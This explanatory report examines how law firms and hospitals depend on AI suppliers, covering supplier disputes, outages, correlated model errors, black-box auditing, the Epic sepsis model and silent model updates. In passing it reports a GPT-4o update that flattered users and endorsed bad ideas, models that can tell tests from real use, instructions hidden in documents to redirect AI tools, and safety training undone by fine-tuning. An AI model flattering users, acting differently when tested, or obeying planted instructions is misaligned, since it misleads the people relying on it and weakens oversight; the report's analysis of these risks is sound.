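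OpenAI also stood to gain, since it sells Codex, a competitor to Cursor. IDC argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Developers faced the same deadline whether or not OpenAI's distrust was sincere.

Those developers had not signed the contract and had no say in its terms, but they had some protection. Anyone with a separate OpenAI account could have kept using OpenAI's existing models inside Cursor, though Popular AI notes that some of Cursor's most convenient features would have been missing. Cursor also offered other models and said that OpenAI's made up only about 5% of its traffic. Within hours, one of Anthropic's founders said the company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext.

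On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of cutting it off, and set no new date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and gives more developers and businesses access to Astra. The agreement also includes stronger protections for the use of the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has disclosed the financial terms. Clubic relays suggestions that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI, but treats them as speculation.

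Developers kept access to their models, but for three months they couldn't plan with confidence. Moving work to another model in October turned out to be unnecessary, but a software company that did nothing was lucky. Any product built on a rented model carries a similar risk if the model's supplier also sells a rival product or if the product changes owners. A law firm buying such a product should ask how much notice the supplier must give the product's maker, since the firm can't count on getting more.

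### Retired models and ordinary breakdowns

Suppliers also routinely withdraw old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after users complained. When a supplier permanently retires a closed model, every customer must move to a newer one and test it.

Retiring a model affects careful firms most, because they lose the results of the tests they ran on it. The 23% of Menlo's respondents who changed nothing in a year may have had good reason to keep a model whose weaknesses they knew. Retirement can also make old work impossible to repeat. If an auditor used a model to sort a client's transactions in 2024 and a regulator questions the result in 2027, she may be unable to run the same model again. She can at least keep the inputs, the outputs and the exact name of the version. When a supplier gives notice,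 the firm can schedule tests of the replacement for a quiet month, which it can't do for an outage.

Outages seem to have become more common. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla: AI Outages Are Becoming a Business Reliability Problem* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, a company that measures internet performance. Ookla analysed 3.72 million problem reports that Americans submitted to the website Downdetector about four AI services and two cloud services between January 2025 and April 2026. It counted a day as a major disruption when reports about a service exceeded ten times their normal daily volume. The leading AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

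These figures count complaints, which depend on the number of users as well as the number of faults. On Ookla's measure, Claude had a major disruption on 43% of the days in the quarter. At most a tenth of the days in any period can exceed ten times that period's average, so the "normal" level must be lower than the quarter's average. It may come from an earlier period when fewer people used Claude. If a service has five times as many users as it had in its baseline period, an ordinary day will produce about five times as many complaints, and a fault that only doubles them will count as major.

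The comparison between services is even weaker. ChatGPT has a huge number of users, so it probably gets many complaints on an ordinary day, and it takes far more to reach ten times that number. ChatGPT's two days and Claude's 39 therefore don't mean that Claude was about 20 times less reliable. A count of days also doesn't distinguish 15 minutes of slow answers from an afternoon without any, or a fault in the model from one in the cloud service or login system. Some of the increase from six days to 51 is probably real, but the data can't show how much. A firm would learn more by recording when its own tools fail during working hours.

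### Fierce competition

One could reasonably object that suppliers face too much competition to mistreat their customers safely. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. Prices of individual models have fallen tenfold. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

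This competition gives customers better models at lower prices. It also eased the Cursor dispute, because comparable models were available and Anthropic was eager to supply more. OpenAI's notice would have been far more serious if one company had been years ahead of the others.

But the leader can change without the market becoming less concentrated. The 2023 shares for the same three companies give an index of 2,693, slightly below the 2,770 for 2025. Smaller suppliers held more of the market in 2023, so including them would raise the 2023 index more than the 2025 one, and the overall index may have fallen a little. Either way, business customers still rely mostly on a few companies.

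Market shares can also change a great deal while few customers switch, because total spending has grown so fast that a supplier can gain share mainly from new work. Wang and colleagues found that spending on all three leading suppliers rose strongly, and OpenAI lost share even though its customers spent more with it. A firm that has used the same supplier since 2023 may be just as dependent as before, even if the leading suppliers compete hard for new customers.

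The 81% figure has a similar limitation. A company might use OpenAI for its office chatbot, Anthropic for coding and Google for searching documents. Unless it has arranged for one supplier to take over another's work, each task still stops when its own supplier fails, and the company has more suppliers that could fail.

Open-weight models offer another way to avoid depending on a few suppliers, since anyone can download and run them. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures judged that they trailed the best closed models by nine to 12 months. That gap seemed to matter to businesses. According to Menlo, open models' share of business use fell from 19% at the end of 2024 to 13% in mid-2025 and 11% by the end of the year. One respondent had started with the open models Llama and DeepSeek, then moved everything to closed models because the open ones couldn't keep up.

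A gap of nine to 12 months between open and closed models matters much less for a backup, because the firm would fall back on a model about as capable as the one it used a year earlier. If that earlier model summarised contracts well enough, an open model of similar quality will probably do so for an afternoon. The low share of spending on open models therefore shows that firms prefer closed models for everyday work, but it isn't evidence that open models would fail them in an emergency.

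### What a second supplier can do

The value of a backup depends on how often the two suppliers fail at the same time. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause, such as an outage at a data centre they both use, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The backup still removes nearly 90% of the downtime, but it is far less reliable than it would be if the failures were independent.

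This calculation assumes that the second supplier can accept the extra work, but after a large outage thousands of firms may try to switch to the same few rivals at once. The rumour about ChatGPT on 3 September remains unproven, but the risk is serious enough that a firm should ask whether its contract guarantees any capacity.

A firm also has to know how often the backup is wrong and adjust its checks. If it skips checks on routine memos because its usual tool rarely gets them wrong, it may have to check every memo from a less accurate backup until the usual tool returns. A firm can estimate the backup's error rate in advance by running a sample of its ordinary work through both tools every few months. It should repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model.

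Many professionals can't arrange a backup model themselves. The litigator's firm can't connect CoCounsel to another supplier when Claude goes down, because Thomson Reuters makes that decision. The firm can ask Thomson Reuters which model would take over, whether anyone has tested it on legal research and whether users would see a notice. It can also buy a second product, after checking that it doesn't run on the same model. The firm can start that check with the product makers' registers of subprocessors.

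Running a model on its own machines protects a firm against more kinds of loss. No supplier can withdraw or change the firm's copy, and the firm can keep an old version for as long as it needs to repeat old work. Thomson Reuters gains some of this control with its own model, Thomson. But running a model takes suitable computers and people who know how to maintain them. A small law firm may have neither, and its own server might fail more often than Anthropic's.

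A firm can take a middle course by renting an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Tully and colleagues name hosts such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together. If its host fails, the firm can rent the same model from another and avoid much of the testing a new model would need. It should still run a short test, because hosts may configure the model differently.

Politics may limit the choice of open models, since many of the strongest recent ones come from China. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, a report by two US House committees proposes banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. Cursor, which built one of its own models on a Chinese one, told the committees it would explore phasing such models out. Under such a ban, firms would still have the copies they had already downloaded, but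 those with government clients might no longer be able to use them.

A backup model, whether it comes from a second supplier or runs locally, can still hallucinate or repeat the first tool's mistake. It also doesn't preserve the skills of staff who use AI all day, since they just switch to another AI tool. A firm may not need a backup for work that can wait until the afternoon, but for urgent work the last backup is a person who can do it without AI.

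## The same error in many places at once

A second supplier can keep a firm working through an outage, but its model may be wrong about the same questions as the first supplier's. Two systems have correlated errors if they are wrong on the same cases more often than independent systems would be. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, or on algorithms so similar that they fail on the same cases.

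Monoculture is different from supplier concentration. One supplier can sell several models that fail on different questions, and products built on the same model can use sources and checks different enough that they rarely fail together. But rival suppliers can train their models on the same public web pages and produce the same mistakes. A regulator could therefore break up the largest supplier without making the models' errors less alike.

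Gaps in shared training data can produce such mistakes. Suppose one kind of case makes up 1 in 1,000 of all cases, and several companies train their models on the same random sample of 1,000. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such case, and then every model may get that kind wrong. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that, for simple yes-or-no classifiers, such errors can be impossible to remove without more data. If an error instead comes from chance in training, retraining on the same data may correct it.

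### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Suppose two lawyers review the same memos, and each misses 10% of the serious errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of the errors get past both. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, then

share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With *r* at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second lawyer catches nearly half of what the first one missed, but a firm that assumed independence would expect her to catch 90%.

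The same formula applies when a firm has one model check another. Suppose each model answers 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions and gets 100 wrong, and a lawyer looks at every question on which they disagree. An error gets through only if both models give the same wrong answer. The table assumes that when both are wrong, independent models give the same answer a third of the time, as they would by picking at random from the three wrong options, and correlated models do so 60% of the time, a rate researchers have measured.

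| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 855 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3 | 33 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The second model is still worth having, because it costs little to run and exposes 67 of the first model's 100 errors. But the firm may trust the agreed answers too much. If the errors are independent, a $50 check that finds 90% of errors is worth making on an agreed answer only when a mistake would cost more than about $13,600. With a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to about $1,500. The correlated models also agree more often, on 888 questions instead of 813, and the firm could easily take the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

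### How often rival models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

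When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. The models' résumé scores also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, though anything unusual in the human ratings would make the models look more alike than they are.

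On the Hugging Face questions, two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company (by 6.6 percentage points) or had the same base architecture (by 7.6 points). Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The regression there implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies share a wrong answer 60% of the time. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the implied rate rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two points. Professional firms mostly buy the more accurate models, so a firm that adds a rival supplier may gain less independence than it expects.

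Some pairs of models made the same errors for no apparent reason. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A law firm that compared its suppliers' names would have counted the two models' answers as separate opinions.

However, random guessing is too low a standard. Exam writers often include one wrong option that tempts people who half remember the rule, so two students who had never met would often both choose it. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which a firm needs to know before relying on a second model. And there are far fewer ways to be wrong on a multiple-choice question than in a legal memo.

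Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than the marker scored too high, because wrong answers they shared with the marker counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the marker's own company. A firm that tests its drafting tool this way will probably underestimate the tool's error rate, unless people also check a sample of the answers.

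### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard, and each model gets 55% of those wrong but only 5% of the other 900. Each model is then wrong on 100 questions overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models will be wrong on about 32 questions, instead of the 10 that their overall error rates suggest. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, though the models may have nothing in common.

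Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty. Using a method from educational testing, they estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then tested whether two models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

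The adjustment can also remove too much. Because nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, the method infers difficulty from the models' errors. If a shared flaw makes every model in the data fail on the same questions, the method will classify those questions as hard and find no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. The models appeared unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. When models from other companies were added, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or whether the collection was too uniform to reveal a correlation.

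A self-published study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), supports the same conclusion as the difficulty adjustment. It found substantial agreement between models across 27,842 questions, but the typical correlation was about zero after accounting for difficulty. Failures hardly clustered by developer. The study lists a bot as co-author and deserves little weight by itself.

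A firm deciding whether to trust an answer that two models agree on should use the unadjusted correlation, since a shared error gets past the check whatever its cause. The cause matters when the firm decides how to deal with shared errors. If some questions are hard for every model, buying from another supplier won't help much, and the firm should send those questions to a person who finds them easier. If two models share a blind spot, a third model with different training might catch the error.

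### Forecasts by models and by people

Shared model errors would be more worrying if they passed into people's judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models now, gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. A model's error on a question was its stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

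The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If each model's errors vary by the same amount, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Some of the models' training data probably included outcomes of the forecast questions, but removing the suspect questions barely changed the result.

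This measure has its own baseline problem, because models that know equally little about a question will look alike even if they don't share any particular misconception. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be 0.5 too high whenever the event didn't happen and 0.5 too low whenever it did.

To test whether people had absorbed the errors, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from shortly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from February 2023 or later, on 179 questions that were open at the launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but mostly because the later forecasts and the models' predictions were both closer to the truth. After adjustment for that, the community moved an extra 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points that separated its earlier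 forecast from theirs (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The three models also came out after February 2023, so forecasters then could have consulted only earlier models. And the Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of the three, so its members had little reason to defer to them. A junior lawyer facing an unfamiliar question and a deadline has more reason to defer to a model.

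Spiro also found that before ChatGPT existed, people's errors varied by topic in much the same way as the models' did later (a correlation of 0.87). Five topics are too few to establish the pattern, but the similarity would make sense if models learn human mistakes from human writing. In that case, a professional may miss the same errors as her tool, which would make her check of its output less independent than it seems.

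### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In Cohen and colleagues' summary, a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker, but its correlated failures can leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two law firms each have one place for a graduate, and they choose from the same pool in random order. One graduate is outstanding and the rest are equally good. The partners at each firm fail to identify her as the best 10% of the time, independently of the other firm. An algorithm fails only 4% of the time, but when it does, it fails for every firm that uses it. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

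| | The other firm relies on its partners | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm relies on its partners** | 49.5% | 46.8% |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 52.8% | 48.0% |

Each firm improves its chance of hiring the graduate by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each firm's chance is 48.0%, down from 49.5% when both relied on their partners. The graduate is also worse off, because the chance that neither firm hires her rises from 1% to 4%.

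The example assumes that the firms compete for the same person, that neither takes account of its effect on the other, and that the partners' mistakes are independent. If partners at both firms overlooked her because they shared a prejudice about her university, relying on people would lose much of its advantage. The better choice also depends on how often the algorithm overlooks her. Below 1% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. Above about 5%, a firm whose rival used it would do better to rely on its own partners.

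In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that when organisations build their systems from shared components, such as the same training data or foundation model, the systems tend to reject the same people. If ten lenders all use one model, an applicant rejected by one of them is likely to be rejected by the others.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with their résumé scores. In one version, 20 firms had the same vacancy and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same quarter and the other 75% would get no interview. The 20% figure doesn't measure unfair exclusion, because some of those applicants were unsuited to the job and 20 competent human recruiters would also reject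 many of the same people.

Applicants did better in a second version, in which each firm filled one place and each applicant could accept only one offer. With a shared model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they ranked higher, on average, because the favoured ones could choose between several offers. People who could apply to only a few firms were also at less of a disadvantage. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

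### What insurers have noticed

An insurer can pay a few claims at a time much more easily than hundreds at once, so it needs to know which customers might fail together. For this reason, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, separates concentration from correlation. The report warns that companies may think they have spread their risk across different AI systems when those systems rely on similar data, architectures or decision logic, according to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026). A shared error might emerge only gradually, through similar claims, complaints and lawsuits against organisations with no apparent connection, whereas an outage is obvious on the day it happens.

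The report draws on 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026. Thirty-six were with Zurich's own executives, and Zurich commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. The interviews are useful evidence of what people who price risk worry about, but they can't establish how often different systems fail together. The insurer Allianz Commercial also counts shared language models and training data as a systemic risk. According to cash.ch's *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen laut Allianz rasant*, Allianz says confirmed AI losses seem few so far but believes the number hides a much larger problem.

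That shared errors harm professional work is still an inference. Kim and colleagues and Spiro found shared errors in answers to test questions, résumé scores and forecasts, but did not trace any bad professional advice to them. Court cases about invented citations show that many lawyers have run into the same kind of error. But lawyers who each cite a different fake case have not made the same mistake, and comparing their documents would expose the fakes. To show harm from a shared error, an investigator would need to find the same false statement of law in the work of unrelated firms, along with records of which model each firm had used. Such records are scarce, since few of the cases involving American lawyers in Charlotin's database name a tool.

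### When diversity costs too much

Firms can reduce shared errors by using different models, but some will then be using a worse one. Suppose 100 firms each need a memo, and the best model is wrong 2% of the time while the next best is wrong 10% of the time. If all the firms use the best model, they can expect two wrong memos in total. If half of them switch to the other model, they can expect six. At $20,000 a mistake, the switch costs their clients an extra $80,000 on average. If the second model were wrong only 2.5% of the time, the extra cost would be $5,000.

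Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and variety in their hiring simulation. Among the markets that used language models, firms were least successful at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's result would suggest. They were most successful when they used the latest model from each of several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

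Paying for diversity makes more sense when many simultaneous errors do more harm than the same number spread out. A client who loses $20,000 through a wrong memo is no worse off because 99 other firms made the same mistake, but an insurer that covers all 100 firms might go bankrupt. An applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects has nowhere left to apply. If many banks overvalue the same kind of loan, they may all have to sell at once, which lowers the price each one gets.

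A single firm can often avoid the trade-off by doing the work with the best model and using a different one only as a checker. The weaker model's mistakes then reach the memo only if someone wrongly accepts its objections, though each false alarm takes up a lawyer's time. The best checker may not be the second most accurate model. To choose one, the firm can run the main model on questions whose answers its lawyers have already verified, then count how many of the main model's errors each candidate catches and how many of its correct answers each candidate disputes.

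## Testing a model that outsiders cannot open

A firm can test a model without the supplier's help by giving it questions the firm's lawyers have already answered and having them mark its answers. This is enough to find some faults, but others are almost impossible to find without the model's weights or the supplier's records.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access an auditor might have.

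| Access | What the auditor gets | What it lets her do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She sends inputs and reads outputs | Measure how often the system fails on chosen cases, and try by hand to make it misbehave |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures |
| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity, with freedom to retrain it | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study how the model represents ideas, and bring out hidden abilities |
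| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, code and the supplier's internal test results | Trace a fault to its source, and find out whether the model saw the test questions during training |

An auditor could have a full copy of a model's weights and still not know what text its maker trained it on.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many inputs that no finite number of queries can rule out a fault without further assumptions. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and move step by step towards a failure. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor who can retrain a model may also find abilities that its maker tried to remove, because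 training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. If she can only query the model, she has to collect examples and look for a pattern. White-box access would also let her test whether the model's internal activity contains any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence that politics doesn't affect the answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analysed a large model this way.

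Suppliers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run tools on the supplier's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the supplier's offices. Nuclear inspectors already visit sensitive sites, and financial auditors have legal duties to keep their clients' secrets.

Transparency is not always what a user needs most. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes its advantages: the outputs are direct evidence about the system in use, the auditor can choose new cases, and the same test works on systems of any design.

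The litigator who uses CoCounsel wants to know how often its memos misstate the law, and she can measure this by marking a sample of them. Casper and colleagues object that queries don't let an auditor study a model separately from the filters around it. But testing them together benefits the litigator, because her clients receive the work of the whole product, including the searches and instructions that Thomson Reuters adds. She couldn't learn about those from Claude's weights.

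Query testing is much weaker when someone else chooses the tool's inputs. An opponent in a lawsuit could hide an instruction to the AI in the documents he hands over, and testing the tool on a random sample of ordinary documents would not show how it reacts to that instruction. An auditor with white-box access is more likely to discover which hidden instructions work. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers can't otherwise judge what it means when an audit finds no problems.

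### What 300 clean answers show

A deployer can work out how much a clean test proves. Suppose a tool gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that *n* answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

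p ≈ 3/n

If lawyers mark 300 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

| Answers marked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. Before it starts, the firm has to decide how many answers to mark. If it keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors, the calculation no longer holds.

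The limit also covers only errors that the markers would notice. If they would catch only half of the errors, finding none in 300 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to 2%. The answers must also be independent. If the firm writes 30 questions and rewords each ten times, the model may get all ten versions of a question right or wrong together, so the test could provide little more evidence than 30 answers would.

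Past work makes good test material. A firm's old memos are less likely than published test questions to be in the model's training data. Tests based on old memos also look like ordinary requests, which helps because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

Even a well-designed test is of limited use against rare errors. If one wrong drug dose in 10,000 is too many, a hospital would need about 30,000 error-free trials to show that its tool is safe enough. The hospital would do better to add a separate program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

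A test that finds no errors can also become misleading when the firm's work changes. Suppose 5% of a firm's memos concern a new statute, and the tool gets 15% of those wrong but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 0.75%, so a random sample of 300 memos has about a 10% chance of containing no errors. If the statute later accounts for 40% of the firm's memos, the tool will be wrong 6% of the time, even though the tool itself has not changed. The firm could have reduced this risk by testing memos on the new statute separately.

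Long tasks are even harder to test. AI agents carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as searching a database, opening files and drafting a document. If each of 40 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong and the agent never corrects itself, about 33% of its tasks will contain an error. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, so the firm can't calculate the error rate from single steps and has to test whole tasks. If a lawyer takes two hours to mark each task, marking 300 will take 600 hours. The agent may also rely on websites and files that change between the test and its real work.

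### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already faced this problem with a much simpler tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a proprietary model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic had reported that the model's area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, was between 0.76 and 0.83. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

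In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve was only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

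*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model at other hospitals produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The top score matches Epic's own figure, so Epic's claim may have been accurate for some hospitals. To find out whether it was one of them, a hospital had to test the model on its own patients.

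*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the gap, including the first model's use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate by repeating what they had noticed. The researchers could measure the model's failures from its scores alone, but they had to know which inputs it used to suspect this cause.

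Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic staff members. The researchers then tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had each adjusted it. To compare the four, they set each system's alert level so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

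| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Risk score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, independent researchers largely confirmed the developer's figures. The new model also beat the old one at all four health systems, where the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

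The table also shows why one hospital can't simply rely on another's test. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time (last row). At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. The excluded patients were already very ill, so doctors may have recognised many of them without help.

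The results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. In the table, an alert is correct if the flagged patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. A nurse who sees a high score may want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. By that measure, only 2% to 4% of high scores were correct, though a vendor could truthfully quote either set of figures.

The new model was already guiding care during the study, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

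Independent testing seems to have contributed to a better product, but many hospitals have been slow to respond. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, used the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### When the model changes under the same name

Unlike the hospitals using Epic's model, users of a closed language model often don't know which version they have. A silent change alters a model's behaviour under the same product name, without notice that would let users retest it.

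In an early test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. Those marks didn't make the programming worse, but they could break a product that ran the output automatically. The models are long out of date, but the study shows that a change that is harmless to some users can cause problems for others.

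OpenAI made a more obvious mistake on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the model had started flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. The company said its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt something was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. A lawyer who asked ChatGPT that weekend whether her argument was strong may have got a more encouraging answer than she would have the week before.

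In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One fault, which sent requests to the wrong kind of server, affected less than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic said its own tests had not detected the decline users were reporting. The faults were in how Anthropic ran its models, so a customer could have received worse answers even though the model's name and weights had not changed.

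Members of the AI Consortium, the British forum on AI in finance, said suppliers' updates could create correlated risk, since one bad update can affect many firms at once. Suppliers can at least announce their changes, as Anthropic did with the stricter filter on the restored Fable 5.

### Fixed versions and repeated tests

Programmers who connect to a model directly can often request a specific dated version, so that a newer one doesn't replace it without warning. Their test results then stay valid longer, but only until the supplier retires that version. People who use a chatbot or a finished product usually can't choose the version. The litigator can ask Thomson Reuters to show the model version on each memo, and a firm can sign a contract that requires the supplier to announce model changes.

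Staying on one model version doesn't protect against faults like Anthropic's. Thomson Reuters could also change its own instructions or search software without changing the model. A firm that depends on the tool therefore needs to repeat its test.

A firm that retests an AI tool should use the same questions each time so that it can see which answers changed. Suppose a tool gets 285 of 300 questions right in January and 276 in March. If the two tests had used different questions, this fall from 95% to 92% could easily be chance. But suppose the questions were the same, and the firm finds that 12 answers went from right to wrong and only three from wrong to right. If the tool hadn't changed, each of these 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so the firm has good reason to investigate.

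A firm that runs such a test every week and investigates whenever the chance is below 5% should expect two or three false alarms a year. It can repeat the test before doing anything expensive.

Questions that the tool always gets right are not much use for detecting small changes. A firm might keep a second set of questions that are difficult for the tool, since those answers are likely to change first. This set would overstate the tool's error rate in everyday work, so the firm still needs a random sample of that work to estimate the rate.

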